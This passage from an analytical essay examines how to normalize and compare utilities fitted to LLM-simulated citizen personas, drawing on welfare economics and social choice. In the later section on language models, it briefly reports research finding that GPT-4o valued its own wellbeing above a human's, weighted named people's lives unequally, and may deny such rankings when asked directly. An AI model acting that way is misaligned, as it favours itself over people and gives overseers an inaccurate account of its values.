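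We can also say exactly when unequal stakes distort the average. Write each persona's true utilities as aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the normalized function and aᵢ is how much the persona really cares per normalized unit. Then for any outcome x,

mean of aᵢvᵢ(x) = (mean of aᵢ) × (mean of vᵢ(x)) + Cov(a, v(x))

where the covariance is taken across personas. If people who care a lot have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, the last term is zero and normalizing leaves the ranking alone. In the flood example, the only persona who wants the wall is also the one with the most to lose, so the term is large. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that in a big enough population with certain statistical regularities, even very noisy information about utilities and how they compare often suffices to find the best option or one close to it. That is reassuring about random errors in people's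 scales, but stakes that vary with income, health or where someone lives aren't random errors.

According to MacAskill and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility only represents the strength of preferences, the 0–1 rule is the only way to compare it between people. He took this as a reason to doubt that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because two people can be at the same point between their worst and best outcomes without being equally well off. MacAskill and colleagues reply that variance normalization is another way to compare utility using the same information. But equal variances don't measure welfare either, so this reply doesn't resolve Hausman's doubt about welfare.

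Another answer is that the 0–1 rule is fair. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that John Isbell in 1959 and Uzi Segal in 2000 defended it on this ground. On this view, society should treat everyone's best outcome as equivalent, and likewise everyone's worst, whether or not people enjoy them equally. Elections similarly give equal weight to the votes of people with much to lose and people with little to lose, and nobody takes the result as a measure of welfare.

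I think this reply is sound within its limits, but it weakens the case for averaging utilities, which was attractive because votes discard intensity. If normalized utilities don't measure how much people care relative to one another, they still show which outcomes each person cares about most, but not whether the river persona has more at stake than the hill personas. It is also doubtful that one can treat a persona unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair only to a person, not to a theory. The fairness argument applies to personas only insofar as they stand for real citizens.

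Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 can give odd results even between real people. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich and a poor person face small gambles over $1. The 0–1 rule treats the dollar as equally important to both. Fleurbaey and Zuber also worry about how the rule handles risk aversion. Suppose consumption, c, runs from 0 to 1, and three increasingly risk-averse people have lottery utilities of c, √c and the fourth root of c, which also run from 0 to 1. At a consumption of 0.2, a small increase raises their utilities by 1, 1.12 and 0.84 times the increase, respectively. The moderately cautious person therefore has a stronger claim to it than the risk-neutral one, but the very cautious person has a weaker claim than either. Fleurbaey and Zuber see no good reason for such reversals, and instead give everyone the same marginal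 utility at the poverty line.

Aziz offers a justification that makes no comparison between people. Set everyone's worst outcome at 0, and suppose that some outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible total of normalized utilities. Then no other outcome can give every person more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the utility they get from this one, because its total would exceed the maximum. This remains true if we rescale anyone's utilities. However, the same proof works with any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer equal ranges.

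Theorists also normalize because they can prove little otherwise. They often judge a voting rule by its distortion, the worst possible ratio between the best available total utility and the total that the rule achieves. Aziz notes that useful limits on distortion can't be obtained if utilities are unbounded. Normalizing helps only modestly, since *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that even with normalized utilities, the distortion of the best voting rules grows as a power of the number of candidates.

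### A full voice for noise

A simulator might not form any preferences when simulating some personas, but the fit will still produce utilities for them. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the program that answered at random had an average confidence of 58.7% and fitted utilities that were not all equal, because 20 random answers rarely split exactly in half.

We can estimate how unequally a raw average would weight a decisive persona and one that answers at random. With 8,965 pairs and 500 outcomes, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs. In the simplest fit, where the noise in a utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, chance alone gives each pair's utility gap an error of about 0.28. Averaging over 36 pairs reduces this to roughly 0.28/6, or 0.05, which is the standard deviation of the random persona's utilities. A persona with GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% would have utilities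 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, if they followed a bell curve. The raw average would therefore give the decisive persona almost 50 times as much weight as the random one. Variance normalization makes their weights equal, and range normalization makes them roughly equal, since both sets of utilities would have a similar shape.

How much random answers distort the total after variance normalization depends on how correlated the other personas' utilities are. Suppose 100 of 200 personas answer at random. Once every persona's variance is set to 1, their combined noise has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. If the other 100 have an average correlation of 0.3, their combined utilities have a standard deviation of about 55, so the noise mostly affects the ranking of options with nearly equal totals. But if the other 100 are uncorrelated, their combined utilities also have a standard deviation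 of 10, and noise makes up half the variance of the total.

A persona with real preferences on only one subject has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it puts one outcome 2 units above the rest and answers at random about the other 499, its fitted utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.10. Most of that spread comes from the favourite, but a substantial part comes from the random answers. Dividing by 0.10 multiplies the errors of 0.05 by ten, so the persona adds noise of almost half a standard deviation to the ranking of 499 outcomes it doesn't care about.

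Some failures are easier to spot. A simulator that always answers "A" splits every pair exactly 10 to 10 once the researcher swaps the order of the options, so all the fitted utilities are equal and there is nothing to normalize. The researcher can also detect random answers from held-out accuracy, which was 50.3% for the random program and 92.0% for GPT-4o. A researcher could leave out personas that score near 50%, but this would exclude both citizens with no opinions and citizens whom the simulator can't imitate, and the second group's opinions would be missing from the average.

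### Exaggeration by personas that don't strategize

Another common defence of normalization is that it protects against exaggeration. Aziz notes that if people report utilities and the highest total wins, anyone can get their way by reporting enormous numbers. Equal scales prevent this, but people can still misreport their utilities in subtler ways.

Suppose a person with true utilities u reports v instead, and every pair of outcomes is equally likely to be nearly tied. By the voting-power reasoning above, the person's expected benefit is proportional to Cov(u, v). If the rule fixes the range of v, the best report gives 1 to every outcome the person values above their own average and 0 to every outcome below it. If the rule fixes the variance of v, the covariance is greatest when v is proportional to u, so an honest report is best. *Comparing utilities* calls variance normalization strategy-proof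 in this sense, which holds only if people share beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. Demski reports that the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warns that such beliefs are far from shared in practice, and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad.

The five-outcome example supports his claim. P1's favourite is A, but C wins under variance normalization. If P1 knew the other personas' utilities, it could report (1, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.2), pretending that C was its worst outcome. A would then win with 2.87, ahead of B and D with 2.61 and C with 2.50. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalization that respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

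Simulated personas normally have no opportunity to exaggerate their preferences strategically. The simulator answers one comparison at a time as one citizen, without seeing the other citizens' answers, and it doesn't report a number that it could inflate. It would have a reason to distort its answers only if it knew they would train another model and cared about the result. For an ordinary simulator, preventing strategic exaggeration is therefore a weak reason to normalize.

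The researcher who writes the personas' descriptions could still exaggerate their preferences. If a description calls a citizen passionate and certain, the simulator may answer more consistently, which raises the persona's weight in a raw average with fixed noise. Giving every persona the same range or variance prevents this. But the researcher could also describe someone who cares about only one listed outcome, and variance normalization would then give that persona up to 11 times as much influence on that outcome as an even-split persona has.

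## What could make one person's unit of utility comparable with another's?

Giving every persona's utilities the same range or variance, so that each persona has an equal say, avoids the question of who cares more. To answer it, we would need a unit of utility that means the same for the nurse as for the electrician. William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern utility theory, saw no way to compare "the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another", in a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote. Economists and philosophers have argued about such comparisons ever since.

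### Robbins's denial

The best-known sceptic of such comparisons is the economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins (1932) was attacking an argument for redistribution that he thought most English economists accepted. It held that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins objected that the premise is about one person at different incomes, while the conclusion is about two different people. He added that the theory of prices never requires such comparisons. It assumes that a customer would rather have a loaf than anything else sixpence would buy, and that the baker would rather have the sixpence, but it assumes nothing about which of them enjoys the exchange more.

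Robbins illustrated the difference with two disagreements. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B might each claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test wouldn't settle it either, because it would be, as Robbins wrote, "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

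Robbins accepted that people constantly compare satisfactions, but he thought they relied on convention. Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction. If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, we could call the view hateful but could not refute it. Robbins was happy to assume equal capacity because it was convenient and he believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. He objected only to calling the assumption scientific. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his dispute with fellow economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

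### Which rescalings leave the information unchanged?

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen made the dispute more precise by asking what information utility numbers contain, as determined by which rescalings leave that information unchanged. If two sets of numbers contain the same information, a social rule has to rank the options the same way for both. Sen and later writers, including Kevin Roberts, classified the possibilities. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility function, and every a is positive.

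| Information | Rescalings that change nothing | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | any order-preserving change, different for each person | each person's own ranking |
| Cardinal, not comparable | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | also the sizes of one person's gains |
| Cardinal, comparable units | auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone | also gains between people |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | auᵢ + b, with the same a and b for everyone | also who is better off |

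Utilities fitted to one persona at a time belong in the second row. Ranking outcomes by the sum or mean of the personas' utilities requires the third row but not the fourth, because the separate shifts bᵢ add the same amount to every outcome's total. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts this with Rawls's principle of favouring whoever is worst off, which requires comparing people's levels of utility.

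The nurse and the electrician show the difference. The railway gives the nurse a utility of 3 and the electrician 0, and the tax cut gives the nurse 0 and the electrician 2. If we add 10 to the nurse's numbers, the railway still has the higher sum, 13 to 12. But the worst-off person now has 0 with the railway and 2 with the tax cut, so a rule that favours the worst off picks the tax cut. If we add 10 to the electrician's numbers instead, the sums are the same, but the worst-off person has 3 with the railway and 0 with the tax cut, so that rule picks the railway.

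But Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparable levels must also accept comparable units. Suppose the nurse in one situation is exactly as well off as the electrician in another, and we find a second such match at a different level. The nurse's gain between the two levels must then equal the electrician's, which gives us a common unit. We can calibrate a Celsius thermometer against a Fahrenheit one in the same way, using the freezing and boiling points of water. Range normalization also relies on two matches, but it assumes that everyone's worst outcomes are at the same level and that everyone's best outcomes are too.

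Cardinal utilities are of limited help if their units aren't comparable. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of his conditions. The method must work for every combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not make anyone a dictator. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if the rankings are replaced with cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people.

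The reason is that any two numbers can be rescaled into any other two in the same order. To turn utilities of p and q into p′ and q′, we set

a = (p′ − q′) / (p − q) and b = q′ − aq

The nurse's 3 and 0 could therefore become 0.01 and 0, or 3,000 and 0. If a rule must rank the railway and the tax cut using only people's utilities for those two options, and such rescalings can't affect the result, the only usable information in the nurse's numbers is that she prefers the railway. The rule then depends only on rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies. With comparable units, the nurse's gain is 1.5 times the electrician's under every permitted rescaling, and adding up the gains meets all of Arrow's conditions. Normalizing also avoids Arrow's theorem, because it drops the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on those two.

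Asking people how strong their own preferences are wouldn't make their units comparable either. Franz Alt (1936) studied a person who can judge whether moving from y to x is a bigger improvement than moving from w to z. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, shows that, under suitable conditions, such judgments determine the person's utilities up to a shift and a scale. If society treats two changes as equally good whenever every individual does, social utility must be a weighted sum of these individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about gambles. But neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's determines the weights.

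### Just-noticeable differences

Francis Edgeworth suggested a common unit in 1881, when he wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". The smallest improvement that one person can notice would count the same as the smallest that anyone else can notice. Psychologists call this a just-noticeable difference, and usually define it as the smallest increase that a person detects at least 75% of the time.

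Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, revive the idea using a model of choice that Duncan Luce published in 1956. Luce noticed that nobody can taste a single extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. A drinker is therefore indifferent between 100 grains and 101, between 101 and 102, and so on, yet most people are not indifferent between no sugar and a spoonful. In his model, someone strictly prefers x to y only if

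u(x) − u(y) > δ

where δ is the size of a just-noticeable difference in units of utility. Doubling both u and δ changes none of the person's choices, so we can set δ to 1 for everyone. Utility then counts noticeable steps. If the nurse gains two steps from the railway and the electrician loses one, we can compare the gain with the loss using only their choices.

To show that society should add up these steps, Argenziano and Gilboa consider how to divide goods among people who each care only about their own share. Their main axiom, Consistency, applies when only one person's share changes. Society must prefer the change if that person does, and must treat it as negligible if that person can't notice it. A change of one step is therefore at the threshold for both the person and society. Every person's step must then be worth the same to society, namely one social step, δ₀. If two allocations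 differ by whole numbers of steps for everyone, we can move from one to the other step by step, which gives

u₀(x) = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁(x₁) + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ(xₙ)

where u₀ is society's utility, xᵢ is person i's share and c is a constant. The smaller the differences a person notices, the more weight that person's utility gets.

Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar formula in 1975 from a different axiom, under which society accepts a change if at least half its members notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. With two people, this lets society take a cent from one and give it to the other, as long as only the recipient can tell. Argenziano and Gilboa think this feels like deception, since small losses may add up. Consistency does not apply to such a transfer because it changes two people's shares.

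Averaging Thurstonian utilities in fixed-noise units applies Edgeworth's idea, whether or not the researcher intends it. If the noise in a utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, every persona chooses the better outcome 75% of the time when the gap is 0.67. Everyone's just-noticeable difference is therefore the same size and gets the same weight. The nurse who picks the railway 93% of the time has a gap of 1.48, or 2.2 just-noticeable differences. The electrician who picks the tax cut 69% of the time has a gap of 0.50, or 0.7 of a just-noticeable difference. Luce's model would treat the electrician as indifferent, but the Thurstonian average still includes this smaller gap.

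The match is exact only if every outcome has the same variance. In Mazeika and colleagues' model, each outcome has its own variance, so the utility gap needed for a 75% preference is 0.67√(σx² + σy²), which differs from pair to pair. Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem also doesn't cover this use of the idea, because it relies on changing one person's share without changing anyone else's, and a railway affects both the nurse and the electrician.

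Giving more weight to people who notice finer differences isn't obviously right, but Argenziano and Gilboa defend it with cases in which it agrees with common moral views. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice a 501st dollar. Counting noticeable differences therefore favours reserved parking for disabled drivers and higher taxes on the rich, without assuming that either policy is fair.

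Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case where the result seems unfair. A wine connoisseur and a novice are to share an excellent bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur gets the excellent one, because the connoisseur perceives many steps between the wines and the novice perceives few. This seems particularly unfair if the connoisseur developed that palate by being rich enough to drink good wine. Their reply is that the novice can learn. In their two-period model, a person's sensitivity to good wine starts at A and rises towards A + B with drinking, so it can be worth giving the novice some good wine now to increase enjoyment later. The reply depends on B being large. A novice who has little taste and can't acquire more still gets almost none of the good wine.

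A more serious problem is that choosing consistently is different from caring a lot. The connoisseur might pick the better of two wines every time but hardly mind getting the other. A parent choosing between two treatments for a sick child might waver for days because each has serious risks. Tiredness also makes answers noisier, so a night-shift worker would count for less than a rested neighbour even if a flood would be equally bad for both. Defenders of the unit could restrict it to choices people make when rested and well informed. But they would still have to separate noise caused by weak feelings from noise caused by hard decisions, and they couldn't do that from choice frequencies alone.

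### Choosing between lives

Harsanyi imagined a single observer who compares everyone's position. The observer has preferences between a railway and a tax cut, and also between being the nurse with a railway and being the electrician with a tax cut. Philosophers call the second kind extended preferences. To have them, the observer must imagine living in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes.

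Suppose the observer has an equal chance of being each of n people and follows expected utility theory. Let V(x, Rᵢ) be the value of living in situation x with person i's characteristics, Rᵢ. The observer then ranks situations by

[V(x, R₁) + V(x, R₂) + … + V(x, Rₙ)] / n

which is the mean utility. Since the same function V scores every position, all the terms are in the same unit.

In principle, we could find the exchange rate by varying the odds. Tell the observer that there is a 40% chance of being the nurse and a 60% chance of being the electrician, and ask which policy would be better. If the observer is indifferent, then

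0.4 × nurse's gain from the railway = 0.6 × electrician's gain from the tax cut

so the nurse's gain is 1.5 times the electrician's. With equal chances, the observer would choose the railway.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think it makes sense to prefer being someone else, even though the nurse could not possibly be the electrician. They compare it to a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket before realising that he himself was spilling it. Perry could believe that a certain shopper was making a mess without believing "I am making a mess", even though he was that shopper. Similarly, someone can prefer one position in the world to another without imagining that two people are identical.

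The main objection is that observers may disagree. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values the chance to contribute to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value knowledge so much as a financial adviser, but that doesn't change what he values now, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

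Harsanyi argued that everyone should rank lives identically if the description of each life includes the genes, upbringing and experience that explain the person's preferences. His reason was that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

He gives the example of someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If c is comfort, e is excitement and t is age, we could represent this person's preferences by either of two functions:

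U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

V is U multiplied by 100/t, where t is the person's age, so at any given age the two functions rank all combinations of comfort and excitement identically. With comfort held at 60 and excitement at 40, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.93 at age 60, while V falls from 18.85 to 6.55. Neither change shows whether the person likes getting older, because age determines the preferences and is not one of the things being compared. Similarly, a universal law of how causes produce preferences does not give everyone the same preferences between lives.

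If observers disagree, the exchange rate depends on whom we ask. Suppose a second observer is indifferent when the chance of being the nurse is 60%. For this observer, the electrician's gain is 1.5 times the nurse's, so the tax cut wins. Averaging the two observers' utilities would require a common unit for them, which is the original problem.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine other ways to combine observers' rankings and find that a version of Arrow's theorem is an obstacle. One proposal, by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, counts one life as at least as good as another only if every observer agrees. With many observers, this leaves most lives incomparable. If even one observer thought education made life worse, we could not conclude that more education, other things being equal, makes life better. Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping the condition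 that the ranking of two lives depend only on how observers rank those two. Normalization also drops this condition.

Observers can also overrule people about their own lives. Suppose Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker, both prefer situation w to situation z for themselves. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, and would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w. If we respect both unanimous agreement and each person's preferences about their own life, we get a cycle:

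Olga in w > Olga in z > Neil in w > Neil in z > Olga in w

To avoid this, Olga would have to accept Neil's preferences about Neil's life when she imagines being him. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why she must. She might think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if she had them. We could count only preferences that agree with the facts about which life is better, but that makes the account circular if those facts are supposed to come from people's preferences.

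Harsanyi could reply that V is meant to describe how much satisfaction people get from their lives, not which lives an observer admires. If so, observers who disagree are making different estimates of the same quantity, and at least one of them is wrong. Greaves and Lederman acknowledge that he sometimes writes this way. I think this is the better version of his view, but it makes extended preferences only evidence about satisfaction, so the common unit has to come from satisfaction itself.

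### Asking people how much they care

Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives. One is to compare people by how many places apart two options are in each person's ranking, which amounts to using Borda scores. The other is to accept that some desires simply are stronger than others, as when one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. In that case, the obvious method is to ask people to rate how strongly they feel from 0 to 10.

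This gives a common unit only if a 7 means the same thing from everyone, and good evidence suggests it doesn't. In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, even though Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked them to rate how much say several fictional people had, based on short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Chinese respondents gave the same fictional people higher ratings than Mexican respondents did, and adjusting for this difference reversed the original result.

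More recently, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked over 3,000 Americans recruited online to rate things for which the correct answer was the same for everyone. People used the rating scale in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to their demographics.

The words on a scale can also hide differences in intensity. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk studied people who experience some tastes unusually intensely. On a scale that ends at "very strong", their ratings can look much like everyone else's, because each person compares a taste with the strongest ones they know. The difference is clearer when people match the intensity of a taste to the loudness of a sound. A scale from "don't care" to "care extremely" could have the same problem. If people take "extremely" to mean as much as they ever care about anything, their answers are already close to range-normalized.

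Ratings still contain useful information. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people who give low ratings to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods are more likely to leave them, and that the probability changes fairly steadily along the scale. But this is a pattern across large groups, and it could hold even if two particular people used the scale very differently.

Vignettes can correct for such differences. Suppose the nurse and the electrician each rate how strongly two fictional people feel, one who would quite like longer library hours and one whose house floods every spring. They then rate their own preferences.

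| | Library user | Flood victim | Own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2 | 10 | 6 (railway) |
| Electrician | 2 | 6 | 5 (tax cut) |

The nurse cares more on the raw ratings. But her rating of her own preference is halfway between her ratings of the two vignettes, at (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.50, while the electrician's is three quarters of the way, at (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. So the electrician cares more after the correction, and the tax cut wins.

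As with the thermometers, the correction matches the scales at two shared points. It corrects for different uses of the numbers only if the nurse and the electrician imagine the flood victim's feelings as equally strong, and if each rates themselves on the same scale they use for the vignettes. If the electrician underestimates how much floods upset people, the correction exaggerates how much he cares about tax.

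### Whether there is a fact, and whether anyone can know it

Each of these units is an imperfect guide to how much people care. That is evidence against a common unit only if a comparison must be verifiable to be true. Robbins's argument is mainly about verification. He held that observation and introspection could never settle the assumptions behind comparisons, "whether they are true or false", so those assumptions could still be true. Harsanyi accepts that we often make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but says that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He thinks comparisons are hardest when we can't share an experience. For example, if a group of people claim to love a form of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may never know whether they enjoy it as much as they claim.

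In some cases it is also hard to believe that there is no fact about who gains or loses more. Greaves and Lederman mention a $5 donation that buys a mosquito net for a child at risk of malaria. The child's expected gain is surely greater than the donor's loss. They conclude that a theory of well-being has to make sense of such comparisons or be abandoned. Broome also has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, and thinks the difficulty of basing comparisons on preferences is a problem for theories that recognise only preferences. These arguments are persuasive for large differences, but they don't show that there is an exact exchange rate between a nurse's interest in a railway and an electrician's interest in a tax cut. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) models comparisons as an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

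If there is a fact about who cares more, normalizing everyone to the same scale is an estimate of how much each person cares, and in the flood-wall example it is a bad one. If there is no such fact, equal scales can't misrepresent how much people care, although they might still be unfair. But then the person by the river doesn't really have more at stake than the people who want a park, which few would accept.

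The most plausible position is that there are some facts about how different people's utilities compare, but we know only the clearest of them. Where we don't know who cares more, the effect of giving everyone equal weight depends on the unit. A single-issue persona has far less influence over its cause if we expect everyone's range of utilities to be equal than if we expect everyone's standard deviation to be equal. If we know nothing about the personas, we have no reason to prefer either expectation.

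## Can a language model's answers show how strongly different personas care?

Most people would agree that someone who could lose a house to a flood has more at stake than someone who would like a park nearby. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about what people want and fear, so its answers might reflect the same judgment, and perhaps finer ones. A researcher could estimate how strongly a persona cares from how consistently it chooses, how it rates its own feelings, how much money or safety it would give up, and how the model compares its gain with another persona's.

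### Four kinds of answer

Choice frequencies require no extra data collection, since the researcher needs them for the fit anyway. But the fit can't separate strong feelings from low noise, so the nurse's larger utility gap shows that she cares more than the electrician only if their answers are equally noisy. If hers are less noisy, perhaps because her description is more stereotypical, the two may care equally.

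The simulator can also answer as each persona and rate how much an outcome matters from 0 to 10. These ratings are comparable only if a 7 means the same strength of feeling for every persona. People use rating scales differently, and a simulator that imitated them well would copy those differences, so better imitation could make the ratings less comparable. Simulated ratings also tend to bunch together. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that models asked directly for numbers give typical answers, which vary far less than people's. It instead collects answers in words and converts them to ratings by similarity of meaning. That may widen the spread, but it doesn't give different personas a common unit.

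Measuring trade-offs avoids the problem of noise. Suppose we ask the nurse whether she would pay $100, $200 and so on for the railway to go ahead. The price at which she is equally likely to say yes or no stays the same however random her other answers are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models fifteen choice tasks, including lists of prices, and estimates preferences and behavioural parameters together. But to compare personas by price, we have to assume a dollar matters equally to all of them. If the nurse earns $90,000 and would pay $300 for the railway, while the electrician earns $45,000 and would pay $200 to stop it, the nurse would pay more dollars but a smaller share of her income (0.33% against 0.44%).

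Questions about risk need a similar assumption. A persona that would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its home to get the railway cares more than one that would accept only a 1-in-10,000 chance, provided that losing a home is equally bad for both. The simulator's own attitude to risk may also affect the answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimates of risk preferences varied nearly fourfold between model families. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, agents built from survey answers reproduced the main effects seen in real respondents on every scale except risk tolerance.

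A researcher could instead ask the simulator whether losing the railway is worse for one persona than losing the tax cut is for another. This puts the simulator in the position of Harsanyi's observer. Its answers would have to depend on the size of the losses, not on which person it favours. They would also have to be consistent. If the nurse's loss is 1.5 times the electrician's, and the electrician's is twice a teacher's, then the nurse's must be three times the teacher's. For 200 personas, there are 19,900 pairs but only 199 independent ratios, so the researcher could check most of the answers against the others.

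A model's answers could be consistent without measuring how strongly each persona cares. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how GPT-4o traded off the wellbeing of particular people, measured in quality-adjusted life years, a unit of length and quality of life that health economists add up across patients. GPT-4o still weighted people very differently, ranking the activist Malala Yousafzai highest and Vladimir Putin lowest. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The questions asked which outcome the model preferred, and asking which loss is worse for the person affected might reduce this favouritism. But Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny ranking lives when asked outright, so a direct comparison of two citizens might produce a diplomatic "both matter equally" instead of an estimate of what each has at stake.

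### The case for a shared instrument

When people rate their own feelings, nobody can check whether two people use the scale in the same way. Simulated personas, by contrast, all answer through the same network, in the same question format, and the same rule turns the network's scores into a letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that this rule is exactly the conditional logit model, which economists have used to analyse choices since the 1970s, and that the scores can therefore serve as utilities. Sampling adds randomness in the same way for every persona. A gap of 2 between the scores for two letters means odds of 7.4 to 1, whether the simulator is answering as the nurse or the electrician.

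On this view, raw utilities can be compared across personas because they all come from the same model, so any error should be the same for each. People who feel strongly also plausibly write more firmly and waver less, and a model trained on their writing may reproduce the difference. If descriptions of people who care twice as much produced score gaps twice as large, raw utilities would be comparable even though the personas felt nothing.

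However, using the same instrument for every persona helps only if it measures how strongly they care. Identical sampling noise makes the personas' scores comparable as odds, but equal scores may not mean equal concern, because the descriptions may affect the scores for unrelated reasons.

### Strong preference or easy prediction?

Developers first train language models to predict text, so a natural interpretation of a persona's choice frequencies is that they forecast how people who fit the description would answer. Suppose that these people differ in how much they prefer the tax cut, with mean m and standard deviation s, and that each always chooses what they prefer. If their preferences follow a bell curve, the share choosing the tax cut is

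Φ(m/s)

With m = 0.5 and s = 1, that is 69%, so a perfect forecaster would choose the tax cut 69% of the time. If everyone in the group came to care twice as much, m and s would both double, so their ratio and the forecast would stay the same. The forecaster's choice frequencies therefore contain no information about how strongly the group cares.

A real person's answers also vary from one time to the next, which makes the share depend slightly on how strongly people care. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, the share becomes Φ(m/√(s² + 0.09)). Doubling everyone's intensity then raises the share from 68.4% to 69.0%, a difference too small to detect with 20 answers per question.

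The amount of information in the description matters far more. Suppose one extra sentence about the electrician narrows the range of people who fit the description, halving s but leaving m unchanged. The forecast rises from 69% to 84%, and the fitted gap doubles from 0.5 to 1. A raw average would then give the electrician twice the weight because the profile is more informative.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) evaluates simulated answers as forecasts, scoring models' answer probabilities by how well they predict each person's own answers. One benchmark is how often other respondents gave each answer. But chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict text, so their probabilities may not be well-calibrated forecasts either. If they aren't, it is even less clear what a score gap measures.

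*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives evidence that descriptions determine simulated answers too rigidly. The persona's attributes accounted for about 70% and 73% of the variation in two models' answers, compared with 19% among real respondents. Withholding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona had explained. If a persona has attributes that largely determine the simulator's answers, the persona could seem to have strong convictions.

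Even among people, consistent answers may be a poor guide to how strongly someone feels. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that weaker partisans' answers were no less reliable on a retest than stronger partisans'. If consistency reflected intensity, stronger partisans would be expected to answer more reliably. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because strength of party attachment isn't the same as strength of feeling about an issue.

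A more basic objection is that, as far as anyone knows, a simulated nurse has no feelings about the railway for her rating to reflect. A real nurse who rates it 7 out of 10 may exaggerate, but she has a feeling that the rating can match or misrepresent. The utilities don't even predict effort, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly. A persona's rating can still be right or wrong as an estimate of how much real nurses care, but the only way to check is to measure real nurses.

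### Indifference and the letter A

Indifference is the easiest strength of preference to compare, because a utility gap of zero is zero on any scale. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to show indifference by always picking the same letter, regardless of the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. In support, they also found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices for a wide range of models.

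This is good evidence that when a model always picks the same letter, its preference is often weak. But the models were answering as themselves. When a simulator answers as a citizen, always picking "A" could mean that the citizen is indifferent or that the description doesn't show what the citizen would want. The fit records a gap of zero in both cases, so a fact omitted from the electrician's description would look like a lack of concern.

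Averaging the probabilities from both orders can also distort nonzero preferences. Suppose the simulator's score for "A" is always 2 points too high, and the true score gap between two outcomes is 1. The preferred outcome then wins 95% of the time when it comes first but only 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45. If the true gap is 4, the average is 94%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.74. A persona that cares four times as much as another would therefore appear to care six times as much. Averaging the scores instead of the probabilities would avoid this, because the bias of +2 in one order cancels the bias of −2 in the other.

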